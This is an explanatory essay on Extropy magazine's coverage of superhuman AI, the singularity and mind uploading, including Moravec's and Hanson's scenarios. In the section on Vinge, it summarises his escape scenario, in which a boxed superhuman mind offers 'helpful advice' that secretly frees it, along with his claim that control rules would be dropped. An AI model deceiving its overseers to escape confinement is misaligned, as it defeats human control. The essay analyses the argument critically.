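# Superhuman AI, mind uploading and the singularity in Extropy magazine, 1988–1996

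## What was Extropy, and how much of it can be read today?

*Extropy* was a small Californian magazine about technologies that its editors expected to free people from ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. Seventeen printed issues came out between 1988 and 1996. It was a first regular outlet for transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to go beyond human biological limits. It covered machines more intelligent than people and copying human minds into computers, as well as subjects such as private law, digital money, diet and freezing the dead.

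Max More and Tom Morrow founded *Extropy*. McClellan (1995) reports in *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for the British newspaper the *Observer*, that More, an Englishman with an Oxford degree, met Morrow after moving to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. Both men used invented names, and McClellan explains that Extropians saw an upbeat new name as a first step in self-transformation. More was born Max O'Connor. He signed his articles Max T. O'Connor up to no. 5 and Max More from no. 6, in 1990. "T.O. Morrow" was Tom W. Bell, who signed most of his articles with his real name. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* credits T.O. Morrow with coining "extropy" in January 1988, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* credits him as Tom Bell. The Lifeboat Foundation also traces the word to academic volumes of 1967 and 1978, so Bell was not the first to use it.

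Extropy was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The founders used it as a metaphor for intelligence, vitality and room for growth, and Extropians followed the optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism that the founders promoted. In no. 6, More published his definition of transhumanism as a class of philosophies that aim to guide people towards a "posthuman" condition. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word decades earlier, but unlike More, he expected man to remain man.

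A few other terms recur in Extropian writing. *Superintelligence* is a mind much more capable than any human's, whatever it is made of. *Uploading* means running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer, and the resulting mind is an *upload*. *Nanotechnology*, as the engineer Eric Drexler used the term, means machines built to atomic precision. According to the FAQ, Extropians hoped it would produce robots small enough to repair a living cell, desktop factories able to copy themselves within hours, and computers millions of times denser than those of the day. Uploads could also run on such computers. The *singularity* is the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.

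### From fifty copies to the web

*The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) reports that More and Morrow published 50 copies of the first issue in August/September 1988. The magazine's early subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", a reference to Alvin Toffler's term for the distress caused by rapid change. The subtitle later became "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought". The homemade zine turned into a glossy magazine sold in major bookstores. *Support our future*, an Extropy Institute web page that survives in a 2014 copy, dates the glossy run from 1989. That seems early for a publication that had started with 50 copies the year before.

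The Extropians email list began in 1991 and soon carried much of the movement's daily argument. Sources disagree about when the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that became the magazine's publisher, was founded. The FAQ gives 1988, while *Extropy Institute* (More, 1997) gives 1992 and describes the institute as an outgrowth of the journal. The magazine supports the later date. No. 9, which came out between no. 8 (winter 1991–92) and no. 10 (1993), contained an article headed "Extropy Institute (ExI) Launches".

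The operation stayed small. When McClellan visited in 1995, the Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the email list. More admitted that it was only just scraping by. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web. Both figures may be right, since readers could subscribe without joining. *EXTROPY #17 details* (More, 1996) offers four issues to American readers for $17 and membership, with the magazine included, for $40. More told McClellan that everything he printed had to seem to him scientifically possible. He thought the ideas were less far out than they looked, because they needed no new physics.

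No. 17, for the second half of 1996, was the last issue on paper. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, promised no. 18 on the web that July, but by November he had postponed the move to the end of that month. The move was announced on 14 February 1998. The magazine had left its physical form behind, "now having uploaded" as *Extropy Online*, and would no longer publish separate issues. Goertzel dates the move to 1997, which matches the plan but not the announcement. More relaunched the site in 2002 as a "Journal of Transhumanist Solutions".

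The order of topics in these notices changed too. In March 1997, machine intelligence came near the end of a long list, in a paragraph beginning "Plus", after supplements, smart drugs, investment tips and the abolition of income tax. *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading* (More, 1998) lists artificial intelligence, brain-computer links and uploading first, and another entry covers the ethics of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

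### What the magazine printed

The most convenient contents list for the whole run is Reboil's wiki page *Extropy*, though it omits the first issue and misprints the starting year as 1998. Two issues can be checked against other sources. For no. 17, all nine articles it lists appear in the contents that More announced in August 1996, but it omits a humour piece, the columns and all six reviews. For no. 10, its article titles all match a library-style record in the Neural Archive, which enters the issue as *Extropy n.2* (1993). The two differ only on who wrote a piece on personal identity. Reboil credits J. Storrs Hall, while the archive's index runs the title together with an interview by Dave Krieger. The list seems reliable for articles but not for reviews and columns.

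For that reason, a count by subject should exclude reviews. The table below counts every article, interview or forum in Reboil's list that has a stated subject and a named author. It also excludes editorials, letters, news, glossaries, resource lists, puzzles, humour, Institute announcements and short regular columns. Each part of a serial counts as one piece, and each piece is assigned to one subject, usually based on its title. This gives 94 pieces in nos. 2–17.

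| Subject | Pieces | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchism, private law and self-governing communities | 9 | 5 (three), 6, 7, 8, 12 (two), 17 |
| Life extension and cryonics | 8 | 4, 6, 7, 9, 14, 15, 17 (two) |
| Economics and markets | 7 | 7, 8, 11, 16 (three), 17 |
| Nanotechnology | 7 | 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 17 (two) |
| "Neurocomputing" tutorials | 7 | 4–9, 13 |
| Superintelligence, uploading and the singularity | 6 | 9, 10, 11, 13 (two), 14 |
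| Digital cash and private money | 4 | 10, 15 (three) |
| Everything else | 46 | throughout |

Cryonics means freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. "Everything else" covers love and monogamy, aesthetics, successive versions of the Extropian Principles, wormhole physics, space settlement and an artificial language designed for logic.

Extropy covered politics before it turned to superintelligence, uploading and the singularity. Six of its nine pieces on anarchism and related ideas appeared in nos. 5–8, when Bell was writing on privately produced law and More on "deep anarchy". The magazine's economics reflected the same outlook. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, told transhumanists to accept spontaneous order, which arises from many people's separate actions without a central planner, as a constraint on their plans for remaking humanity. The six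 pieces on superintelligence, uploading and the singularity appeared in nos. 9–14, beginning in 1992. They are David Ross's and Ralph Merkle's articles on uploading, Hans Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace", two articles by Robin Hanson on uploads, and an interview with Ross that has "Singularity" in its title.

Some of the sorting is debatable. A forum on "nanarchy", meaning automated police and defence systems, is listed under nanotechnology but could also go under anarchism. Michael Price's article on wormholes is counted as physics, though its subtitle mentions the singularity. The rule also excludes six items in No. 16 credited only to "various" authors, including one on building brains and one on neural nets. A larger weakness is that titles show only the main subject of a piece, so the count measures prominence and may miss pages on AI in an interview about something else.

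AI ranks first in the table, with 13 of the 94 pieces, about one in seven, but its rank depends mostly on the tutorials. Without them, it would have fewer pieces than any other subject named there except digital money.

### The "Neurocomputing" series

Simon D. Levy's seven tutorials appeared in issues 4 to 9, with the last in no. 13. They covered neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by weighted links, and related methods that also borrow from biology. The second tutorial was on the perceptron, the simplest such network that learns, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in the late 1950s. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. When the output is wrong, a training rule changes each weight *w* to *w* + η(*t* − *y*)*x*, where *x* is the input on that link,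 *y* the perceptron's output, *t* the correct output and η a small step size. A single perceptron can learn to separate two classes of input only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, can divide them.

Part 4 covered self-organisation, in which a network groups its inputs without anyone supplying correct answers. Part 5 was on artificial life, the simulation of lifelike behaviour in software. Part 6 covered genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, score them, and breed the best with random changes over many generations. The last part was on sequential networks, which retain some information about earlier inputs and so can process sequences such as sentences.

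Researchers had already published work on all of these methods. Levy explained how the learning systems of the day worked, and none of the seven titles refers to superhuman machines. Counting the series as early writing on superintelligence would more than double the magazine's apparent output on the subject.

### What survives

For years, the surest way to read an old issue was to buy one. The Institute still had every issue for sale in March 1997, but by November it listed only nos. 1, 4 and 8–17. Some articles also appeared online. In September 1996, *Extropy #17 on ExI web site* (More, 1996) announced full texts of a few pieces from the last issue, and "Order Without Orderers" is reprinted on a blog.

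The main recovery effort came in 2017, when the Institute's own website was slow and broken. In *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, Deku-shrub (2017) reported having pieced together most of the run for H+pedia, a transhumanist wiki. Deku-shrub promises articles on AI "featuring Eliezer", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky was active among the Extropians online, but his name does not appear in Reboil's list.

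In a later comment under that post, Phil Goetz, who had reviewed books for the magazine, said that he had scanned nos. 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 16 and 17, and that only no. 2 was still missing. This implies that the public collection then held no. 6 and nos. 8–15. Months later, another reader found that Goetz's scans were not on the wiki and wrote to him, but got no reply. Goetz added in 2021 that nobody had used the email address he gave. Issues from the middle of the run are easier to find. For example, the Internet Archive has had a searchable scan of *Extropy* no. 10 (1993) since December 2020.

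Citations can send a reader to the wrong issue because the magazine numbered its issues in two ways. No. 10 is also volume 4, no. 2, and no. 17 is also volume 8, no. 2. Hanson's first article on uploads is in no. 13, which García Landa's bibliography entry *EXTROPY* cites as 6.2. The Neural Archive's "Extropy n.2" is no. 10, not the missing second issue. In that missing issue, More, then still writing as O'Connor, reviewed *Mind Children*, Moravec's 1988 book about robots that surpass humans. His review is the earliest item on superhuman machines in Reboil's list.

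## What did the magazine say about superhuman machines and the singularity?

*Extropy* took the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) set out the idea for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. *Extropy* seems never to have reprinted or reviewed the essay. Reboil's contents list for nos. 2–17 shows neither, though it would not show a discussion in an editorial or a letter. More and Vita-More (2013) later reprinted the essay in their anthology of transhumanist writing.

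### Vinge's argument

Vinge started with four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the two together counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

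Vinge expected the change to accelerate out of control because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every such task could design a still better machine, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge also argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because they can try things out only in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. Vinge thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters".

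As of December 2026, four years remain in Vinge's window. AI systems now outperform most people at much intellectual work. They also help build their successors, which is the loop that Good and Vinge described. They do not yet surpass people at everything, and people still direct the research. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work in the twentieth century, but no one did.

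Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, or critics of machine intelligence such as the philosopher John Searle might be right. In that case, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. Computers kept improving, but Vinge still kept the question open. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

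If it could happen, though, he thought no government would stop it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

Vinge also doubted that people could control superhuman machines. Good had called his machine the last invention people need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules so that people could safely examine and use their results. Vinge thought neither method would work.

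Vinge argues against relying on physical barriers by asking the reader to imagine being locked in at home, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters, so they would have a few minutes to notice. Vinge calls this prisoner "weakly superhuman", meaning a mind of human quality that runs fast. A "strongly superhuman" mind would also differ in quality. Vinge doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would add up to one human insight.

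He objects to built-in rules because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, which rivals would then build.

The second objection, about rules, is better than the first. The prison story depends on the machine wanting to get out, as a human prisoner would, and Vinge gives no reason why it must. The argument about rules holds whatever the machine wants, as long as there are rivals and the rules really do make the machine less capable. It applies equally to other precautions, such as running the machine slowly or cutting its data link.

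Vinge writes that the result could be "pretty bad". The human race might die out, and he thought that even this might not be the most frightening possibility. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, as components in devices or as specialists so single-minded that they would now be put in a mental hospital. He compares their position to how people treat animals. As a slender hope, he mentions a rule he attributes from memory to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A revised text, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, omits the rule but keeps the rest of the warning.

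Vinge devoted much of the essay to intelligence amplification, using technology to make human minds more capable instead of building separate artificial ones. He thought this would very likely be easier, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. Many of the projects he suggested were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of one person and one computer, network access away from a desk, better software for group work, and links between nerves and chips for artificial limbs. The internet was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

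He had hoped to show that this approach was also clearly safer, but admitted he could not. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and people carry a deadly competitiveness from their evolutionary past that a mind built from scratch might lack. He therefore recommended amplification as an additional option and did not propose cutting AI research. In the best future he could imagine, people would become their own successors, but even then he wondered what fellow-feeling a greatly enlarged mind could have for the person it had once been.

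### The magazine's own definition

*Extropy* printed lists of new words in nos. 7, 8 and 9. A later compilation, which More (2001) circulated by email, has an entry for the singularity, credited to "Vernor Vinge, 1986". More wrote that most of the words had first appeared in the magazine and that the compilation's last real update was in 1994. He had also just given it a quick edit, so the magazine's wording may have been different.

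The entry describes a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously". In this account, nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading would drive the change, and nobody can reliably conceive of what would come after.

Vinge also thought that the future would become impossible to foresee, but for a different reason. In his essay, the essence of the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, without which fast progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches". In More's glossary, AI is one of four causes, listed after nanotechnology and neuroscience. The acceleration in the glossary's definition is also ours, and we guide it, whereas Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". The glossary has no entry for superintelligence, and the nearest term, "posthuman", means a person of unprecedented abilities.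 A reader who learned the idea from this glossary would have pictured people improving themselves very quickly, with machines as one of the means.

The date is doubtful too. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes Vinge using the word in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, already applying it to the creation of "intelligences greater than our own". More may have been thinking of Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*.

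The compilation also includes "disasterbation". David Krieger, the magazine's regular interviewer, coined the word in 1993 for idle fantasies about catastrophe that ignore how likely it is and how to prevent it. The entry gives ecological collapse and totalitarianism as examples and does not mention machines.

*Traversable Wormholes* (Price, 1993), in No. 11, had the subtitle "Contact! A Post-Singularity Phase Change" and was dated June 1993, three months after Vinge's talk. It discusses wormholes, hypothetical tunnels that would join distant parts of space, and why superhuman minds would want them. Price expected uploading, AI and advanced nanotechnology to arrive before practical travel between the stars. Uploads running on nanotechnological hardware would think about a million times faster than people do. A message to Venus at its closest takes about two minutes, which an upload would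 experience as nearly four years. Without a short cut through space, he argued, a culture of fast minds could not hold together across even one solar system.

Price expected these minds to think more deeply as well as faster. He estimated that, even after allowing a factor of a million for speed, their hardware would have eight to twelve orders of magnitude more capacity than a brain. That would make them strongly superhuman in Vinge's terms. He suggested that if even a thousandfold speed-up carried over to the economy, its doubling time might fall from decades to days.

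Price's draft has the singularity in its subtitle but never discusses it by name. He describes two "phase changes" that each civilisation goes through. In the first, which is evidently the singularity, people develop nanotechnology, redesign themselves and speed up. In the second, they meet the other civilisations of the universe and start to trade. By the magazine's definition, nothing after the singularity should be reliably conceivable, yet Price describes the trade, diplomacy and even military strategy that would follow.

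The title of the Ross interview in no. 13, "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity", leaves open how much of the conversation was about machines.

### Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace"

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the magazine's fullest picture of superhuman machines in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), the first article in no. 10. He argues that human bodies suit the Earth and machines already go further, so as machines become more intelligent, space will belong to them. At first they compete by occupying new territory. As unclaimed territory runs out, success depends on making better use of the matter they already hold, and the best use is computation. Eventually the inhabited universe becomes one enormous computer network, which Moravec calls a cyberspace.

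He estimates how much such a network could hold. The solar system, he says, has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, which could store 10⁵⁴ bits at one bit per hundred atoms. A human mind with a simulated body and surroundings would take about 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people would take 10²⁴. One solar system could therefore hold 10³⁰ cities, far more than the number of stars in the visible universe. A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars could hold 10⁴¹ cities, and 10¹¹ galaxies could hold 10⁵². The online text mistakenly gives 10⁵¹. His atom count for the solar system also seems about ten times too low, since the Sun alone has close to 10⁵⁷ atoms.

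Errors of this size don't affect the argument, because the numbers are so large. More seriously, the calculation covers only storage, and Moravec doesn't estimate the energy or time needed to run the minds.

Moravec then asks how people would fare there. They could enter the network by what he calls downloading, for instance by replacing a failing brain bit by bit with electronics. But he argues that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body, noting that people in a sensory deprivation tank start to hallucinate after twelve hours. A chess program, by contrast, works directly on a compact mathematical description of the game, without any concept of a board or pieces. He imagines such programs becoming at least as clever as people in mathematics, engineering, art and business.

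All these minds must work in a market to earn the memory and computing time they need to survive. Those that produce too little shrink, disappear or merge with others, as companies do. A downloaded human is at a disadvantage because every piece of data has to pass through a simulated world of objects and places, which uses memory and time. Moravec compares such a person to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

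To keep up, the person first gives up the detailed body simulation, then replaces some of their innermost mental processes with more efficient programs bought from the AIs. Eventually nothing remains that Moravec would call human. He describes this without alarm and calls the resulting mind "wonderful". The scenario is a clear case of displacement, in which humans lose income, resources or influence to more capable minds through competition, without violence.

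Whether competition would lead to the loss of human minds depends on who owns what. Moravec's market has banks and traders, so it must have property, and a person with property doesn't have to outwork an AI. By his figures, a human with simulated surroundings needs 10²⁰ atoms, or about two milligrams of carbon. Anyone who owned that much computing matter, and the energy to run it, could stay human indefinitely as long as the AIs respected their ownership.

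People who had to work for a living would be much worse off. They might still find something to sell, because trade can benefit both sides even when one side is worse at everything. But their earnings might not cover the rent, which competition would push towards whatever the most efficient mind could afford.

Moravec also describes incentive and temptation rather than force. Some people could refuse to change and stay poor, though a few might find a niche making "human-flavored art". Those who accepted the changes would grow faster, so human-like minds would become a tiny minority. This conclusion is weaker than a prediction that they would disappear, but it still leaves nonhuman minds in control of the future.

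The essay ends with those minds thinking about the past. A powerful enough mind could remember a human event so precisely that the people in it would be alive again, in a simulation inside the larger cyberspace. If such minds spend even a tiny fraction of their effort on human history, they will replay it many times and in many variations. Moravec concludes that our own present is "almost certainly" one of these replays, and most likely one that never happened physically. He says we cannot tell and can "only wallow in the scenery".

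If each original moment is replayed *N* times, and nobody inside can tell which version they are in, the chance of being in the original is 1/(*N* + 1). By Moravec's figures, there would be enough storage for this: one copy of each of the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived, with their surroundings, would take 10²⁹ bits in total, and a single solar system could hold 10²⁵ such sets.

Moravec's argument has three weak points. The superminds might have no interest in us, and a remembered person might have no experiences. The argument also undermines its own evidence, because Moravec takes his figures from the physics and astronomy we observe. If our world is a fabrication, those observations may be no guide to the universe in which the simulation runs.

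Moravec had written for the magazine once before, in no. 9. "Time Travel and Computing" described how a computer that could send results into its own past could, in principle, have the answer to a long calculation before doing the work. Two issues later, Price adopted the view that physics forbids time travel through wormholes, which would rule out using them for this. He still hoped that tiny wormholes could speed up computers by carrying signals across a chip.

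### The forecasts of 1995

For No. 15, Extropy asked seven people, none of them known chiefly for work on AI, to predict when future developments would happen. They were the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge of the cryonics organisation Alcor, Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, the computer scientists Mark Miller and Nick Szabo, and More.

*A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced "Grading Extropian Predictions", a retrospective on their answers. It mentions two developments they gave dates for, indefinite biological lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters" (presumably machines that would copy themselves using material from asteroids). Neither exists as of late 2026. These examples do not show whether the seven also gave dates for AI or uploading. Tabarrok found a great deal about AI in the archives of the Extropians' online forum, and was "constantly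 surprised" by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk the forum had already covered in 1996.

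## How would minds be uploaded, and what would follow?

In "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec mentioned only in passing how a person might get into a computer. He had described the operation at length in *Mind Children*, which More reviewed in no. 2. Moravec wanted people to upload partly so that they could keep up with intelligent machines. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk.

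### The proposed methods

Moravec (1986) described an early version of the operation in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain. It scans the clump, writes a program that models it, and starts the program on a computer beside the patient. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons. The surgeon then installs tiny relays that can replace the clump with the program, and gives the patient a button that controls them. If pressing the button makes no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty. In *Mind Children*, the robot then lifts its hand out of the skull and the old body dies.

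Moravec also proposed gentler methods. A scanner could copy the whole brain at once. Surgeons could cut the bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two halves and route its signals through a computer, which would slowly learn to do the brain's work. Or a wearable computer could observe a person for years, learn to imitate them and take over when they died. This last method differs from the others because it would mostly reproduce a person's behaviour rather than their brain.

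David Ross, in "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness" (no. 9, 1992), proposed using nanotechnology instead of a surgeon. Machines small enough to travel in the blood would replace each neuron with an artificial one, which would run a program imitating the original and exchange signals with its neighbours as before. The synapses, or junctions between neurons, would gradually become data in a program. Ross wanted the patient to be conscious throughout, because otherwise nobody considering the procedure could be sure of surviving it. But staying conscious is less reassuring than it seems, because the artificial neurons send the same signals as the old ones, so the patient would notice no change even if something had been lost.

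The computer scientist Ralph Merkle preferred to take the brain apart. His article in no. 11 (1993), reprinted in full in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013), opens with a short proof that a computer can model a brain: the brain is a material object, the laws of physics describe material objects, and computers can model those laws. To get the data, someone would have to destroy the brain while analysing it. Since courts would object to doing this to the living, Merkle suggested waiting until the patient was legally dead. Short-term memory would probably be gone by then, but he expected the rest of the information to last for a while. People who died too early for the procedure could be frozen.

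Philosophers still divide the proposals in much the same way. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes gradual replacement from scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer.

### How large a computer?

Merkle first estimated how many bits it would take to describe a brain atom by atom. Each atom's position and type take about 100 bits, and the brain has over 10²⁶ atoms, so the description needs about 10²⁸ bits. He then looked for detail to leave out. A protein molecule needs only 150 bits, because its type fixes the arrangement of its atoms. At 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the total falls to 10¹⁷ bits.

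The lowest figure came from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had analysed experiments on how much people remember of text, pictures and music. He found that they retained about two bits a second whatever the material, which adds up to a little over 10⁹ bits in a lifetime. Merkle settled on 10¹⁸ bits, enough to record every neuron, synapse and nerve impulse.

Merkle estimated the brain's speed in three ways. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses a second gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scaling up from the retina, the best understood part of the nervous system, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴. The third estimate is based on energy. The brain has perhaps 10 watts for useful computation, and moving an impulse one millimetre, roughly the distance between synapses, takes 3.2 × 10⁻¹² joules. That allows about 3 × 10¹² operations a second. Merkle thought the true figure was towards the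 low end but planned for 10¹⁶.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina alone. The retina has a million output fibres, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10¹³ instructions a second.

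In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) simply assumed 10¹⁵ for both memory and speed. He had compared other people's estimates two years earlier in *Lillipution Uploads* (Hanson, 1992), an internet newsgroup posting that is the source of the memory figure for Moravec below.

| | Memory (bits) | Speed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Hanson | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

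Accepting Merkle's thousandfold higher estimate of the speed required would delay the hardware by only two decades, because Moravec calculated that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, but they fill large halls, whereas Merkle had hoped for a cubic centimetre. Nobody has uploaded a person. The harder question is how much detail a model can omit before it stops behaving like the original. Merkle's own range runs from 10⁹ to 10²⁸ bits.

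### Would the copy be the same person?

Moravec distinguished two views of what a person is. On the "body identity" view, a person is a particular piece of matter, so the upload is an impostor and destroying the original brain is killing. He held the "pattern identity" view, that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a message such as "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books contain it.

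Duplicates are the difficult case. Moravec imagined a machine that scans and dismantles a traveller, then builds a copy at each of two destinations. He argued that both copies are the traveller, so if someone kills one immediately, the person lives on in the other. But if both live for a year first, they will have become different people, and killing one would murder a unique human being. He admitted that he could not say exactly when one person becomes two.

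Merkle cared more about the size of the errors. Any model of a brain will eventually drift from the original, as weather forecasts drift from the weather. But brains already keep working despite changes of temperature, a few beers and the death of thousands of neurons. He saw little reason to say that the real person had gone if uploading changed their behaviour less than a night's sleep does. He imagined an upload answering "Nope, I'm me" when asked whether it thought it was someone else.

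A perfect impostor would give the same answer, so Merkle's test cannot persuade anyone who believes in body identity. The problem with Moravec's view is that after a year the two copies are different people, yet each has an equal claim to be the traveller, and one person cannot be identical to two. His best reply is that survival comes in degrees and matters more than strict identity. He came close to saying this when he wrote that a recent backup would save most of a person, though not all.

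Richard Kennaway surveyed the dispute in 1992 and found few points of agreement. One, quoted in *Liberating Minds from Brains*, was that an original and a duplicate who both survive are separate persons. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argued that uploading is no more or less puzzling in this respect than bodily transfer, which philosophers had long discussed.

Hanson could leave open whether an upload is the same person as the original, or whether it feels anything. An upload must act like the original either way, and employers pay for what workers do.

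### Hanson's economics of uploads

Hanson began the article after nine years in AI research, halfway through his first year of graduate economics. His first premise was that AI is hard. If so, computers as powerful as a brain will exist before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence, and human labour will still be valuable. If people instead had loyal human-level AIs, he wrote, each person might have the equivalent of a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves, and hardly any reason to work.

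Hanson's second premise was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. Programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without knowing how it works, if they know the language it is written in. Similarly, brain modellers would need to know only how small units, such as synapses or cells, respond to one another. Hanson was confident that a good enough model exists, because physics works locally and brain states survive small disturbances. He expected many failures first, including models that were almost right but went mad or attempted suicide.

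The third premise was that uploads could be copied cheaply. A copy could start work at once, without the two decades it takes to raise and train a child. The upload population could therefore grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies, if someone paid for them.

Hanson worked out who would pay by imagining an upload who practises contract law and doesn't mind either way about having copies of herself. She agrees to a copy if its life would be worth living. The copy starts with nothing, so the condition is

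wage ≥ living costs + loan repayments on its brain and body.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 human lawyers earn $60,000 a year each, and that clients always spend the same total on lawyers, so doubling the number of lawyers halves the wage. The upload is willing to live on $2,000 a year, and each copy must pay another $1,000 a year on the loan for its brain and body. The first copies earn far more than this $3,000, so she keeps making them. At 3,000 lawyers the wage is $20,000, and the humans start looking for other work. Copying stops at 20,000 lawyers, when the wage has fallen to $3,000. If the humans have all left by then, every lawyer is a copy of one woman, and together they pay their lenders $20 million a year, a third of what clients spend.

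If a second upload will accept a life costing $1,500, her copies can work for $2,500. The first woman's copies cannot afford to work for that, so the second woman's copies take over the trade. The wage therefore depends on the workers who will accept the least, rather than on the typical worker. Hanson's argument required only that there be too many of these workers for them to conspire to keep wages up.

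Hanson expected the change to take time, partly because new workers learn most jobs from colleagues. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so they would replace programmers before janitors. Hanson (2000), in *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, quotes a correspondent who objected that early copies would each need a costly computer filling a large room. In the example, that makes the loan bigger and stops the copying sooner, which postpones Hanson's result until hardware gets cheaper.

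Few people today would agree to work for bare subsistence, and Hanson accepted that this would limit the population if values stayed fixed. But copying would multiply the few who did agree. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be the most likely to repay. In the long run, he expected selection to favour uploads who earned the highest return for their whole line of copies. These uploads would give up pleasures that did not pay for themselves, rarely have children, and regard the end of a short-lived copy much as people regard a party they were too drunk to remember.

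The first stage of this selection follows readily from the premises, since it needs only the differences between people who already exist. The later stages are less certain because copying preserves values almost perfectly, so selection has little new variety to act on. Hanson relied on values drifting with age and on members of a million-copy family trying hard to differ from one another. His evidence for the second was a remark that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart.

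### People seven millimetres tall

An upload that thinks quickly needs a body that moves quickly, as small bodies do. Hanson described one about 7 mm tall that would run about 260 times faster than a human on about 16 watts. He gave the calculations in a 1992 posting, which *Extropy* printed in no. 14 as "Lilliputian Uploads". *Lilliputian Posthumians* (Hanson 1998) dates the printed version to 1995.

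The arithmetic is correct. Drexler estimated that a bit of fast memory takes up 40 cubic nanometres, so 10¹⁵ bits fill 0.04 mm³. Hanson gave half the skull to memory and half to processors, so the skull's total volume is 0.08 mm³. A human skull holds about 1,500 cm³, or 19 million times as much, and the cube root of 19 million is about 266. A six-foot person shrunk by a factor of 266 is 6.9 mm tall, with limbs that move 266 times faster.

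The other half of the skull would hold about 600 million processors, each using 90 nanowatts. At full speed they would give off 56 watts of heat and run the mind more than twice as fast as the body could move. Switching off the surplus processors would cut the heat to 24 watts, and slowing all of them would cut it to about 10, so Hanson's figure of 16 watts lies between the two.

Getting rid of the heat is harder. Such a body has about 27 mm² of skin, and to radiate 16 watts its surface would have to reach roughly 1,500 °C. Hanson wrote that these uploads would "glow like Tinkerbell" in air and might live underwater, and that bigger, slower bodies could run much cooler. He also imagined billions of them in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. One billion would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about sixteen large nuclear reactors.

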